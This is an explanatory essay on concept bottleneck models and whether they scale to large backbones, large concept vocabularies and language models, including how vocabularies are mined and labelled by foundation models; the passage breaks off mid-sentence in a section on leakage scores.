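# Can concept-based models scale? Concept vocabularies, faithfulness and evaluation in large neural networks

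## What is a concept-based model, and what would it mean to scale one?

A concept-based model is a neural network that makes its predictions through a layer of variables named after things people recognise. An ordinary image classifier might take in pixels and output "black-billed cuckoo", but the numbers it computes in between have no names. A concept-based classifier first computes scores for properties such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those scores. Someone who doubts the prediction can read the scores, see which ones mattered most, and change one to check whether the prediction changes.

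Most work on concept-based models still concerns images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers, and over 80% of them dealt with images alone. Early models had around a hundred hand-labelled concepts. By 2026, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had more than 33,000 machine-generated concepts. It is far from obvious that what worked for images of birds will also work for large language models.

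*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind that language model, defines a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with a description that people can read. The variable might be a single activation or a direction in the model's internal state, and changing it must be able to change the output. A concept can be as broad as politics, as narrow as ranked-choice ballot counting, or a matter of style such as sarcasm, as long as a domain expert with enough context can tell whether it is present. The full list of concepts a model may use is its concept vocabulary.

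The model's arithmetic does not guarantee that a variable labeled "red wing" responds to red wings. Much of the research on concept-based models tests whether such variables match their labels.

### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which applied an older idea to modern networks. In 2009, two groups had used human-named attributes to recognise faces and animals, but networks that learn the whole path from pixels to answer soon became more accurate, and concepts got a reputation for reducing accuracy.

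A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into concept scores, c = g(x). Most of g is the backbone, the large network that extracts features from the input. The second part, f, turns the scores into a prediction, y = f(c), and is usually small, often a weighted sum. It receives only the scores, never the input itself. If concept labels exist, a CBM is easy to build from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit's output differs from the human label for its concept.

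That gives two losses, which are numbers that measure how wrong the model is. The concept loss compares the scores with the human concept labels, and the task loss compares the final prediction with the right answer. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of combining them.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use, so f has had no practice with the mistakes g makes.
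- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to the scores that g actually produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss, where λ is a number the developer picks. As λ shrinks to zero this becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large it approaches sequential training. In between, training can bend the meaning of a score a little if that helps the final answer.

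They tested all three on two datasets. The first, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers had marked 312 attributes on each photograph but often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then dropped attributes that held for fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. The second dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays, with arthritis severity grades from 0 to 3 and ten concepts from radiologists, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

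| Model | Bird species error | Knee grade error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Unconstrained network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Network with concepts as a side task, no bottleneck | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the knee task, the joint and sequential bottleneck models beat the unconstrained network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. This is not very surprising, because radiologists use those same findings to assign the grade, so the vocabulary fits the task almost by definition.

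On birds, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points for the joint model and by more than 6 for the other two. The network in the last row of the table learned to predict the concepts as an extra task, without having to route its answer through them, and it made the fewest errors of all. So the concept labels helped on birds, and the loss of accuracy came from the bottleneck.

The constraint can also reduce errors when backgrounds change. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place in training and a different kind in testing. The unconstrained network's error rate on species was 62.7%, and the joint CBM's was 48.2%. Wings and beaks appear against many backgrounds, so the background is a less useful shortcut for predicting them.

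These figures are all out of date. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy for a CBM on the same 200 species, compared with 80.1% for the joint model in 2020. The bird test was also well suited to CBMs from the start. The majority vote gives every species a single fixed list of attributes, so a model that gets all 112 right has largely identified the bird.

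### One prediction by hand

Take a made-up detector for the red-winged blackbird with three concepts: "red shoulder patch", "hooked beak" and "black body". For one photograph the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The predictor f has weights 2, −1 and 1, and a bias (a constant it always adds) of −1. The weighted sum, which is called a logit, is

2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.3

and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), turns it into a probability of about 0.79. Now set the first score to 0, as if there were no red patch. The logit becomes −0.2 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.5, the probability falls to about 0.38, and the answer flips to "some other bird".

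The red patch contributed 1.8 to the logit, and removing it lowered the logit by exactly 1.8. This exactness is a large part of the appeal. A person can use the same kind of edit to correct a wrong score, and Koh and colleagues found in simulations that such corrections can cut errors substantially.

However, the calculation is exact only from the scores onward. An ordinary opaque network produces those scores, and the sum would be the same if the "red shoulder patch" unit were responding to marsh reeds in the background. We also can't learn about cause and effect in the world by editing a score. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in an arthritic knee may help a model predict the grade even if causing swelling would never give anyone arthritis.

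Real models are also a bit more complicated than this example. The joint bird model passed unbounded scores to its predictor. Converting them to probabilities between 0 and 1, which are easier to read and edit, raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

### Explaining a model after the fact

The alternative is post-hoc interpretability, which means training the most capable network possible and then looking for concepts inside it. One common tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal activations. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents those activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Neither needs concept labels while the main model is training, which is a big practical advantage. But as Madsen and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows that information is present in the network, not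 whether the network uses it. When Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches on birds, probes on the unconstrained network got 9% of concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck. Roughly nine in ten of those labels are "no", so the error rates make both methods look better than they are, but the F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, also favoured the bottleneck, 0.92 to 0.77. Those results are specific to 2020 networks and their features. The objection that a network may not use the information a probe finds applies however good the features are, because even a perfect probe gives no clear way to change one concept and see how the prediction changes.

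### Faithfulness, leakage and completeness

Three words come up constantly in arguments about whether these models do what they promise.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It differs from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still be wrong about the computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies, which do not always agree.

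Leakage occurs when a predictor uses information in a concept score that the concept's name does not describe. For example, a "sports" score might also encode a person's gender, and the predictor might use that information to make its prediction.

Completeness is how much of the information needed for the task a vocabulary holds. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses full completeness as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the true concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the right answer Y. A second version, which goes back to *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), measures how well the concepts recover a particular model's outputs, whether those outputs are right or wrong. If the model makes many mistakes, a vocabulary could do well on one version and badly on the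 other.

### Three meanings of "scale"

Scaling a concept-based model can mean giving it a larger backbone or a larger concept vocabulary, or applying it to an open-ended task such as writing text. Each strains different parts of the design.

**A larger backbone** is the easy case, at least for accuracy. Tapli and colleagues built CBMs on four image encoders and compared each with a plain linear classifier on the same features. On a 100-category image task the older ResNet encoder reached 91.30% with the plain classifier and 90.12% with the best bottleneck. The Perception Encoder, the strongest of the four, reached 96.56% and 96.14%. The gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4. (The encoders differ in design and training as well as size, so strictly this is evidence about better backbones.)

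In the same study, CBMs made only of linear layers scored above 85% on this task with random letter strings in place of concepts. A model with a strong backbone can score well even when the concept names in its bottleneck are meaningless, so the result above isn't proof that the concepts were responsible.

A better backbone also cannot make up for concepts missing from the vocabulary. When Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird vocabulary to 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM classified 47.6% of species correctly, while a model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%. The image features contained useful information that the 22 concepts could not represent. He considers incomplete vocabularies normal outside benchmarks, since nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

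**A larger vocabulary** creates labeling problems that no backbone can solve. The original bird annotations come to about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers (11,788 photographs times 312 attributes). With 33,000 concepts, the same photographs would need about 389 million. No one is going to pay crowdworkers for that many, so the labels have to come from other models, which also make mistakes.

More concepts do not guarantee steady progress towards completeness either. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations* gives an example in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present. If one concept is left out, the rest predict the answer no better than chance. Real tasks are rarely that extreme, but omitting one concept can still matter far more than adding many others.

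A vocabulary can also become less useful to a person as it becomes more complete. Human studies in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) put the upper limit at 32 concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird model already used 112, and some older explanation methods drew on 1,197. A large vocabulary can still give short explanations if only a few concepts are active for any one input, but those few have to be selected. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that for specialised tasks, vocabularies of thousands hurt interpretability and far fewer concepts often suffice. Knab and colleagues add that simple linear predictors become inadequate for reasoning over hundreds or thousands of concepts, while more complex predictors are harder to read.

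**An open-ended task** changes what the bottleneck can promise. The bird model picks one of 200 species, once. A language model picks the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a list of many thousands, and does so again for every token it writes. A name from three paragraphs back, a rhyme or a closing bracket can decide which token is right. No list of named concepts is going to hold all that. Generative versions of the CBM therefore add a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through any named concept. In Madsen and colleagues' notation the logit for a token y becomes

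logit(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts do not account for. The blackbird detector had no ρ (the bias is a fixed constant and carries no information about the photograph). Once there is one, good output stops being evidence that the concepts matter, because a model could write excellent prose with nearly everything flowing through ρ. Someone has to measure how large ρ is.

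It is also less clear what an explanation of generated text should explain. An explanation of a classifier's output is about why the model chose that label, but Knab and colleagues point out that for a generator it could be about either the attributes of the finished output or the steps that produced it. They find that nearly all existing CBM work avoids this problem by sticking to classification.

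A concept-based model that succeeds with text would not automatically succeed at the narrower tasks. A vocabulary broad enough for the web may include arthritis but lack "bone spur on the inner side of the femur", one of the ten findings the knee model used.

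## How is a vocabulary of concepts chosen?

The knee model could look for bone spurs because radiologists had put them on its list of concepts. Few tasks come with such a list, so someone has to make one. Knab and colleagues separate two questions: which concepts a model should have, and how it will detect them in an input. Earlier papers tended to treat these as one question. The distinction matters because detecting every listed concept perfectly doesn't help if the answer depends on a concept that isn't on the list.

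Most methods start with a list of concepts and then build a detector for each one. Others first group similar pieces of data and then look for a name for each group.

### Completeness and its price

A vocabulary C is incomplete when I(Y; X | C), the measure of missing information from the previous section, is above zero. If the input settles which concepts are present, this quantity has a simple form:

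I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty left after seeing only the concepts, and the second is the uncertainty left after seeing the whole input.

Suppose a model must tell apart geckos, salamanders, snakes and earthworms, all equally common and all clearly photographed. The photograph determines the animal, so H(Y | X) = 0. If the only concept is "four legs", the model can't tell geckos from salamanders or snakes from earthworms, so one bit is missing. Adding "scales" gives each animal its own combination of concepts, and no information is missing. Espinosa Zarlenga also uses scales as a concept that a reptile classifier cannot do without.

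Adding "moist skin" would not improve completeness, because among these four animals it is simply the opposite of "scales". But with 10,000 photographs, it would require another 10,000 labels, and anyone reading an explanation would have a third score to check. The weights would also become harder to interpret. A predictor could put a weight of 2 on "scales" and 0 on "moist skin", or 1 and −1, and after an adjustment to the bias the predictions would be identical. Moist skin would appear irrelevant under the first set of weights but as important as scales under the second.

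Adding a concept never makes a vocabulary less complete, but it can make the vocabulary harder to label and read. Nobody can calculate I(Y; X | C) exactly for real photographs, so researchers measure accuracy instead. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with machine-written vocabularies still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and infers that their concept sets lack information. That is plausible, but inaccurate concept detectors would produce the same gap.

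### From expert lists to lists written by GPT-3

Koh and colleagues relied on human labels, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes the cost of labelling every image as a problem for CBMs. Language models offered a cheap way to extend a list of concepts written by people. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), for example, ChatGPT added "Soundtrack" to the concepts for a model that reads film reviews.

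LaBo, an image classifier introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), does not use a human-written list of concepts. It combines the language model GPT-3 with CLIP, a model trained on images and text that can score how well a phrase fits a picture.

1. GPT-3 answers prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like" until there are 500 sentences for each class.
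2. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a text filter deletes the name of the class.
3. A selection algorithm keeps 50 phrases per class.
4. CLIP scores every image against every phrase that survived.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from those scores. It starts with extra weight on the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for each class.

The third step picks a subset C_y from all the candidate phrases S_y for class y by maximising

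F(C_y) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the chosen phrases, and D(c) is high when a phrase fits images from only a few classes. The second sum adds up each candidate c₁'s similarity φ to the closest chosen phrase c₂, so it is high when every candidate is similar to some chosen phrase. Because a phrase adds less when the set already holds something similar, an algorithm that repeatedly adds the best remaining phrase is guaranteed to score within a fixed factor of the best possible set.

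LaBo used 50 phrases for each of 200 bird species, or 10,000 concepts in total. It classified 71.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 52.6% for an earlier model in which CLIP scored descriptions designed by people, and 75.5% for a plain linear classifier on CLIP's features. The large number of phrases may explain part of LaBo's lead over the human descriptions.

Many of the phrases describe things that a photograph can't show. One of the top three concepts for the Arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". One for the tiger lily is "scientific name is lilium columbianum", which is the class name in Latin and should have been filtered out. CLIP scores these phrases anyway, so the lily's concept score is more or less CLIP's own prediction of the class.

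The selection algorithm also improved accuracy only slightly when it had all the training data, averaging 85.7% across 11 datasets against 85.1% for phrases drawn at random from the same candidates. With one training image per class, the gap was larger (63.0% to 59.2%). When annotators looked at the ten images CLIP ranked highest for each phrase, they agreed that the phrase applied to 14.1% of them for the selected phrases and 22.5% for the random ones. Yang and colleagues think the algorithm favours more specific phrases, which CLIP recognises less reliably, in which case choosing concepts for accuracy made the explanations worse.

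Tapli and colleagues propose checking a concept list before training a CBM on it. They turn the concept scores into probability distributions and measure the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and high when the scores are spread across many concepts. This should catch a noisy list, but it would not flag the tiger lily's Latin name.

### Concepts cut out of images

Building a vocabulary from images avoids non-visual phrases, such as those about breeding grounds. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) takes about 50 training images per class and runs a segmentation model over them to outline objects and their parts. It crops out each region and uses CLIP to convert the crops into vectors. K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k groups around k centres, then sorts these vectors into 2,048 clusters, and each centre becomes a concept. Finally, *DCBM* names each concept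 with the common English word that CLIP places closest to its centre.

The best version reached 82.4% on birds, compared with 85.7% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. It reached 77.9% on ImageNet, a broader dataset with 1,000 categories, well below LaBo's 84.0%. Crops from the dataset itself seem to suit narrow tasks better than broad ones.

The concept names are the weak point. One of the most important concepts for a photograph of a hockey rink was "thirds". Prasse and colleagues suggest this is because hockey has three periods, but that reading is generous. An ambulance photograph was classified correctly with the help of "injection" and "kit", though neither is visible in it. They advise readers to trust the image crop over the name. This is sensible, but readers must then work out what a cluster of crops has in common.

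### How many concepts are enough?

LaBo's accuracy levels off quickly as its vocabulary grows. When trained on all the data, it averaged 79.0% with one phrase per class, 83.8% with five and 85.7% with fifty.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical Design of Concept Sets*, worked out when a small vocabulary should beat a large one. They treat CLIP's representation of an input as a point in a space with d dimensions, and each concept as a direction in that space. A baseline linear predictor learns from n examples using all d dimensions. The concept model is confined to the concept directions. If the inputs spread evenly in every direction, its expected error is

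R_C = [1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × R_b + n[1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × ε

where R_b is the baseline's error, |C| is the number of concepts and ε is the part of the true answer that lies outside the concept directions. ε plays the role that incompleteness played above. The first term gets smaller with fewer concepts. The second gets smaller with a more complete vocabulary, and it counts for more as the number of examples grows.

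In a made-up case with 512 dimensions, error is scaled so that a predictor that has learned nothing has an error of 1. Here, 50 concepts miss a tenth of the true answer (ε = 0.1), while 200 miss a fiftieth (ε = 0.02).

| Training examples | Baseline error | 50 concepts | 200 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The smaller vocabulary predicts better with 100 examples, and the larger one does with 400. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Vocabularies of fewer than 100 concepts did better with little data, and those of more than 200 did better with plenty. The formula also implies that adding a useless concept, one that leaves ε unchanged, makes predictions worse because |C| still grows.

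With a single training image per class, LaBo's accuracy rose from 41.9% with one phrase per class to 63.0% with fifty, although the theory suggests keeping the list short. This may be partly because one phrase per class leaves out far too much. Another likely reason is that LaBo's fifth step initializes the linear layer with GPT-3's assignment of phrases to classes, so each extra phrase brings some knowledge that the theorem's predictor does not start with.

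None of this theory accounts for the person reading the explanation. A common remedy for long vocabularies is to penalise the predictor's weights until each class uses only a few concepts. But *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* points out that different classes use different concepts, so the model as a whole still uses many more than any one class. Someone auditing a whole bird classifier therefore still has a long list to read, even if the explanation for a single bird is short.

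### Atlas: from 6.6 million documents to 33,732 concepts

LaBo and DCBM start from a list of classes, which a model that writes open-ended text does not have. Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, therefore built its vocabulary from text with a pipeline called Atlas, which Madsen and colleagues describe. They wanted concepts that range from broad to narrow, apply to short passages, cover style as well as topic, reflect the training text and make sense to people. They decided against an existing dictionary of 40,000 concepts based on frequent English words, because a single word cannot express a concept such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". They also decided against features from sparse autoencoders, which may not match any idea a person would recognise.

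Atlas begins with 6.6 million documents, balanced across web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Software splits them into 44 million chunks of around 150 tokens each, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, generates 10 to 15 free-form tags for each chunk. For example, a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon gets tags such as "video-games", "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "neutral". Guide Labs chose this model mainly because it was reliable, since a model that broke the required format 1% of the time would spoil about 440,000 chunks.

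This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Many of the distinct tags mean the same thing, so the next stage merges them.

Another model converts each distinct tag into a vector, which puts "missing pet" close to "missing dog". K-means then sorts the 14 million vectors into 80,000 clusters, averaging about 175 tags each. The team tried nine values for the number of clusters, between 100 and 100,000. The clusters became more coherent as their number rose, until the improvement leveled off between 40,000 and 80,000.

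Mistral then rates how well each cluster's tags belong together on a scale of 1 to 10, with separate ratings for tags near the centre, tags at the edge and tags picked at random. To be kept, a cluster needs at least 9, 7 and 8 respectively. About 17,000 clusters fail, which leaves roughly 63,000. Mistral reads 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and writes a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description.

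Many of these labels still overlap. Atlas compares each concept with its 20 nearest neighbours, links the pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.95, and looks for tightly linked groups. A language model writes one new label for each group. The first pass shortens the list to about 39,000, and further passes at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.85 bring it close to its final size.

Madsen and colleagues give that size as 33,732, but their own breakdown shows that only about 33,606 of these concepts came from clustering. The other 126 or so came from lists the team drew up separately: roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

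### Labelling with no negative examples

To label the full training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million chunks. For each chunk, the team traced Mistral's tags to the final concepts they ended up in. This gives only positive labels, because the Pokémon passage, for example, may be about probability even if Mistral did not tag it with "probability".

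An annotator trained only on positive labels could avoid all errors by predicting every concept. The team therefore added a second loss that penalises overconfident predictions for unlabelled concepts without treating all of them as false. The missing negatives also make the usual accuracy measures unreliable, since a correct prediction counts as a false positive if Mistral did not tag the concept. Madsen and colleagues instead use a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly a tag or concept is present in a chunk.

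| What the judge rated | Ratings | Mean score | Chunks averaging at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's original tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 99.9% |
| Concepts those tags were merged into | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 99.7% |
| Concepts the annotator predicted for new chunks | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% |

Merging 14 million tags into 33,606 concepts lowers the score surprisingly little. The score drops more at the annotator step, which is more worrying because Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's predictions. The average predicted label scores just below 3, the score for "moderately present". A label needs only a 2 to pass, which the judge's instructions describe as "minimal connection or only surface-level mention".

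The annotator's scores are also about 3.3 when averaged over concepts but 2.94 when averaged over predictions, so the concepts it predicts most often must tend to score worse than the rest.

The judge is Mistral, which also wrote the tags, filtered the clusters and named them. If it gets a topic wrong, the error can pass through every stage and still receive a good score. Human raters scored the tags and merged concepts for samples of 50 chunks about 0.4 points higher than the judge did, and a small human study found that the names made sense. These results are somewhat reassuring, but 50 chunks can cover only a small part of the vocabulary. The judge is also given only the concepts that the annotator assigned, so its scores don't measure how many the annotator missed.

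### What the settings decide

Science accounts for 38% of the concepts in Atlas, technology and social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Madsen and colleagues write that this spread follows the training corpus "rather than a curatorial choice", but choosing the mix of text was a curatorial choice, even if nobody went through the concepts one by one. Someone balanced the sample so that mathematics, code and academic writing each had a place alongside the entire web, and a different mixture would have produced a different vocabulary.

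The imbalance is greatest for safety. Alignment has 8 concepts, while analysis, geometry and algebra together have more than 3,700. Some of the mined concepts probably cover deception or manipulation as topics, but a text about deception is not necessarily deceptive. Tone has a similar problem, with about 80 labels, so the vocabulary describes how a model is talking much more coarsely than what it is talking about.

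Numerical settings also affect which concepts are included. Whether "tax avoidance" (legal) and "tax evasion" (illegal) become one concept or two could depend on a similarity threshold of 0.85. Chunks of 150 tokens are too short to capture anything that only shows up over a longer stretch, such as an argument that contradicts itself ten pages later. The filter deletes 17,000 clusters but leaves their text in the corpus. Some of those clusters were surely noise, but the language model still learns about the subjects of any that weren't, without having named concepts for them.

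The list is also fixed before training starts. Atlas can include only distinctions that Mistral identified in the sampled documents, but a language model may learn to rely on others.

### Who should choose, and who can change the list later?

For a narrow task with established findings, such as grading a knee, specialists are the obvious people to choose the concepts. The choice is harder when a model's developers and auditors want different things from the vocabulary. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained a classifier on photographs with most cats in one setting and most dogs in another, then tested it on photographs where the surroundings were misleading. They checked by hand that the vocabulary contained no concepts for the surroundings, and the concept model held up better than the baseline. DCBM also lets developers exclude concepts, by typing a word such as "stone" to remove every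 cluster that CLIP places near it. But an auditor would want "indoors" in the vocabulary, to see whether the model was using it.

Selecting concepts only for accuracy is not enough, because a concept can be useless for prediction and still be the one that a regulator or a patient needs to see. For a general-purpose model, the approach in Atlas looks sensible in outline. Mining provides breadth, and people add the concepts that must be there. But people added very few concepts, and they all came from one company.

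Mistakes in the list of concepts matter less when the list is easy to change, as it often is for image classifiers built on CLIP. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's procedure, a language model proposes a concept and CLIP scores it on the training images. The concept stays if its scores vary enough between images and adding it lowers the prediction error on held-out data. Only the small predictor needs retraining. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar admit that the procedure will fail where people have no expertise in the relevant features, because then there is no concept to propose.

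A language model like Steerling-8B is much harder to revise. Adding a concept would require labeling the 11 billion chunks of the training corpus for it, then training the model further so that it has a variable for that concept. Madsen and colleagues say that their recipe can also work through finetuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, but with weaker guarantees than including the concepts from the start.

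## Can a foundation model label the concepts correctly?

People can't label tens of thousands of concepts by hand, so developers get the labels from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. LaBo used CLIP to label images, and Guide Labs labeled text with an annotator trained on Mistral's tags. Mistakes in the labels carry over into the concept-based model, where a variable named after one concept can respond to something else.

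### Post-hoc CBMs: concepts from other data

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid labelling the task's own images with concepts. They freeze a trained network and look for a direction in its features that represents each concept.

To find the direction for "stripes", they take 50 images with stripes and 50 without, from any dataset that has such labels. They run these through the frozen backbone and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary becomes the concept vector c. A new image x, with features f(x), then gets the score

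score = ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²

For example, with features (3, 4) and concept vector (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from these scores.

If the backbone is CLIP, even the 100 example images are unnecessary. CLIP places text and images in the same space, so its encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. The words come from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

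On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the original network classified 70.1% of images correctly. The post-hoc CBM managed 52.0% with 170 concepts from labelled images and 60.0% with 527 concepts from text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding a second predictor, r, that sees all the features:

prediction = g(concept scores) + r(f(x))

This hybrid reached 69.1%, but r is a side channel that can carry information around the concepts, which matters when someone edits the model. In one case, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and the researchers removed the "dog" concept from the model's definition of a table. Across ten such cases, removing the misleading concept and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without r but only 5.8 with it, presumably because r still contained information about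 the removed concept.

They also warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

### Label-free CBMs: copying CLIP's scores

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the use of CLIP to any backbone. Their method has four steps.

1. GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things people commonly see around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name and phrases that CLIP rarely matches to the training images.
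2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase.
3. A new linear layer on top of the backbone learns to produce scores that rise and fall with CLIP's.
4. A sparse final layer, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, predicts the class.

For the third step, take one concept and let q be the new layer's scores across all training images and p be CLIP's. Training maximises

sim = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

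where the bar means rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to each score separately. An image one standard deviation above average counts as 1 and an image three above counts as 27, so the images that CLIP matches most strongly dominate. After training, the method drops any concept with a similarity below 0.45 on held-out images.

The ImageNet model reached 72.0% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Training took at most 20 hours on a single GPU. This was the first CBM at the scale of ImageNet, which has over a million training images.

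Oikarinen and colleagues describe the 0.45 cutoff as a way "to make sure our concepts are truthful", but it only measures agreement with CLIP, so a unit that reproduced CLIP's mistakes exactly would pass. The finished model does make concept errors. For example, it classified a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet because the score for "a hat" was high, and setting that score to zero by hand corrected the prediction. For medical datasets that already have concept labels, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using those labels.

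*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applied the recipe to medicine anyway, labeling chest X-rays using phrases from GPT-4o and a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It split each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. This method produces both labels even when the scores have little to do with the concept.

### Machine labels against human labels

Most papers on these models concentrate on task accuracy. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured the concepts instead. They used three datasets that come with human-defined concepts and known labels, and gave every model the same vocabulary:

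- Shapes3d has computer-rendered objects and 42 concepts, such as "blue wall". The task is to detect a red pill-shaped object.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities and 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses". The task is to predict the gender label.
- CUB is the bird dataset from the first CBM experiments, with the same 112 concepts.

They first compared the machine labels directly with the reference labels. On birds, Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes, had 97% precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and 90% recall (the share of true cases it found). LLaVA-Phi3, a small language model that answers questions about images, had 92% precision and 66% recall, and CLIP had 53% and 58%. On faces, LLaVA-Phi3 was best, at 69% and 67%. On the rendered shapes, CLIP was best overall, at only 32% and 30%.

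Some of these figures overstate how well the models label concepts. CLIP gives scores rather than yes-or-no labels, so the researchers used true labels to fit a cutoff for each concept. The template for LLaVA-Phi3's questions also has a slot for the image's class. If the question names the species, the model can answer from general knowledge about the bird without relying much on the photograph. The face results may understate performance, because the vocabulary includes "attractive" and "pointy nose", on which people also disagree.

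Next they trained a CBM on each set of labels. The cells below give the task F1 score, the concept AUC and a leakage score, in that order. AUC normally means the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
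| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, used directly (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| CLIP, label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

On faces, every machine-labelled model predicted gender at least as well as the model trained on reference labels, even though its concepts were much worse. On shapes, the label-free CBM did nearly as well as the reference model, although its concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the reference model.

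Many of these AUCs are far below 0.5, which is strange because it would mean that reversing the scores would improve them. Debole and colleagues don't explain this, so the exact values need caution, but on each dataset the AUCs rank the three labellers in the same order as precision does.

The researchers also turned off the label-free CBM's filters so that all models kept the same vocabulary. With the filters on, the method might have dropped some of the worst concepts, but not those where the new layer had accurately reproduced CLIP's errors.

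### How the leakage score works

Concepts that have little to do with the answer shouldn't help much in predicting it. Debole and colleagues built their leakage score on this idea. They sort the concepts by how strongly the true labels correlate with the right answer, weakest first. Then they take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the answer, one from the model's concept scores and one from the true concept labels. The gap is the F1 of the classifier using the model's scores minus the F1 of the classifier using true labels. They repeat this for every ℓ up to k, the total number of concepts:

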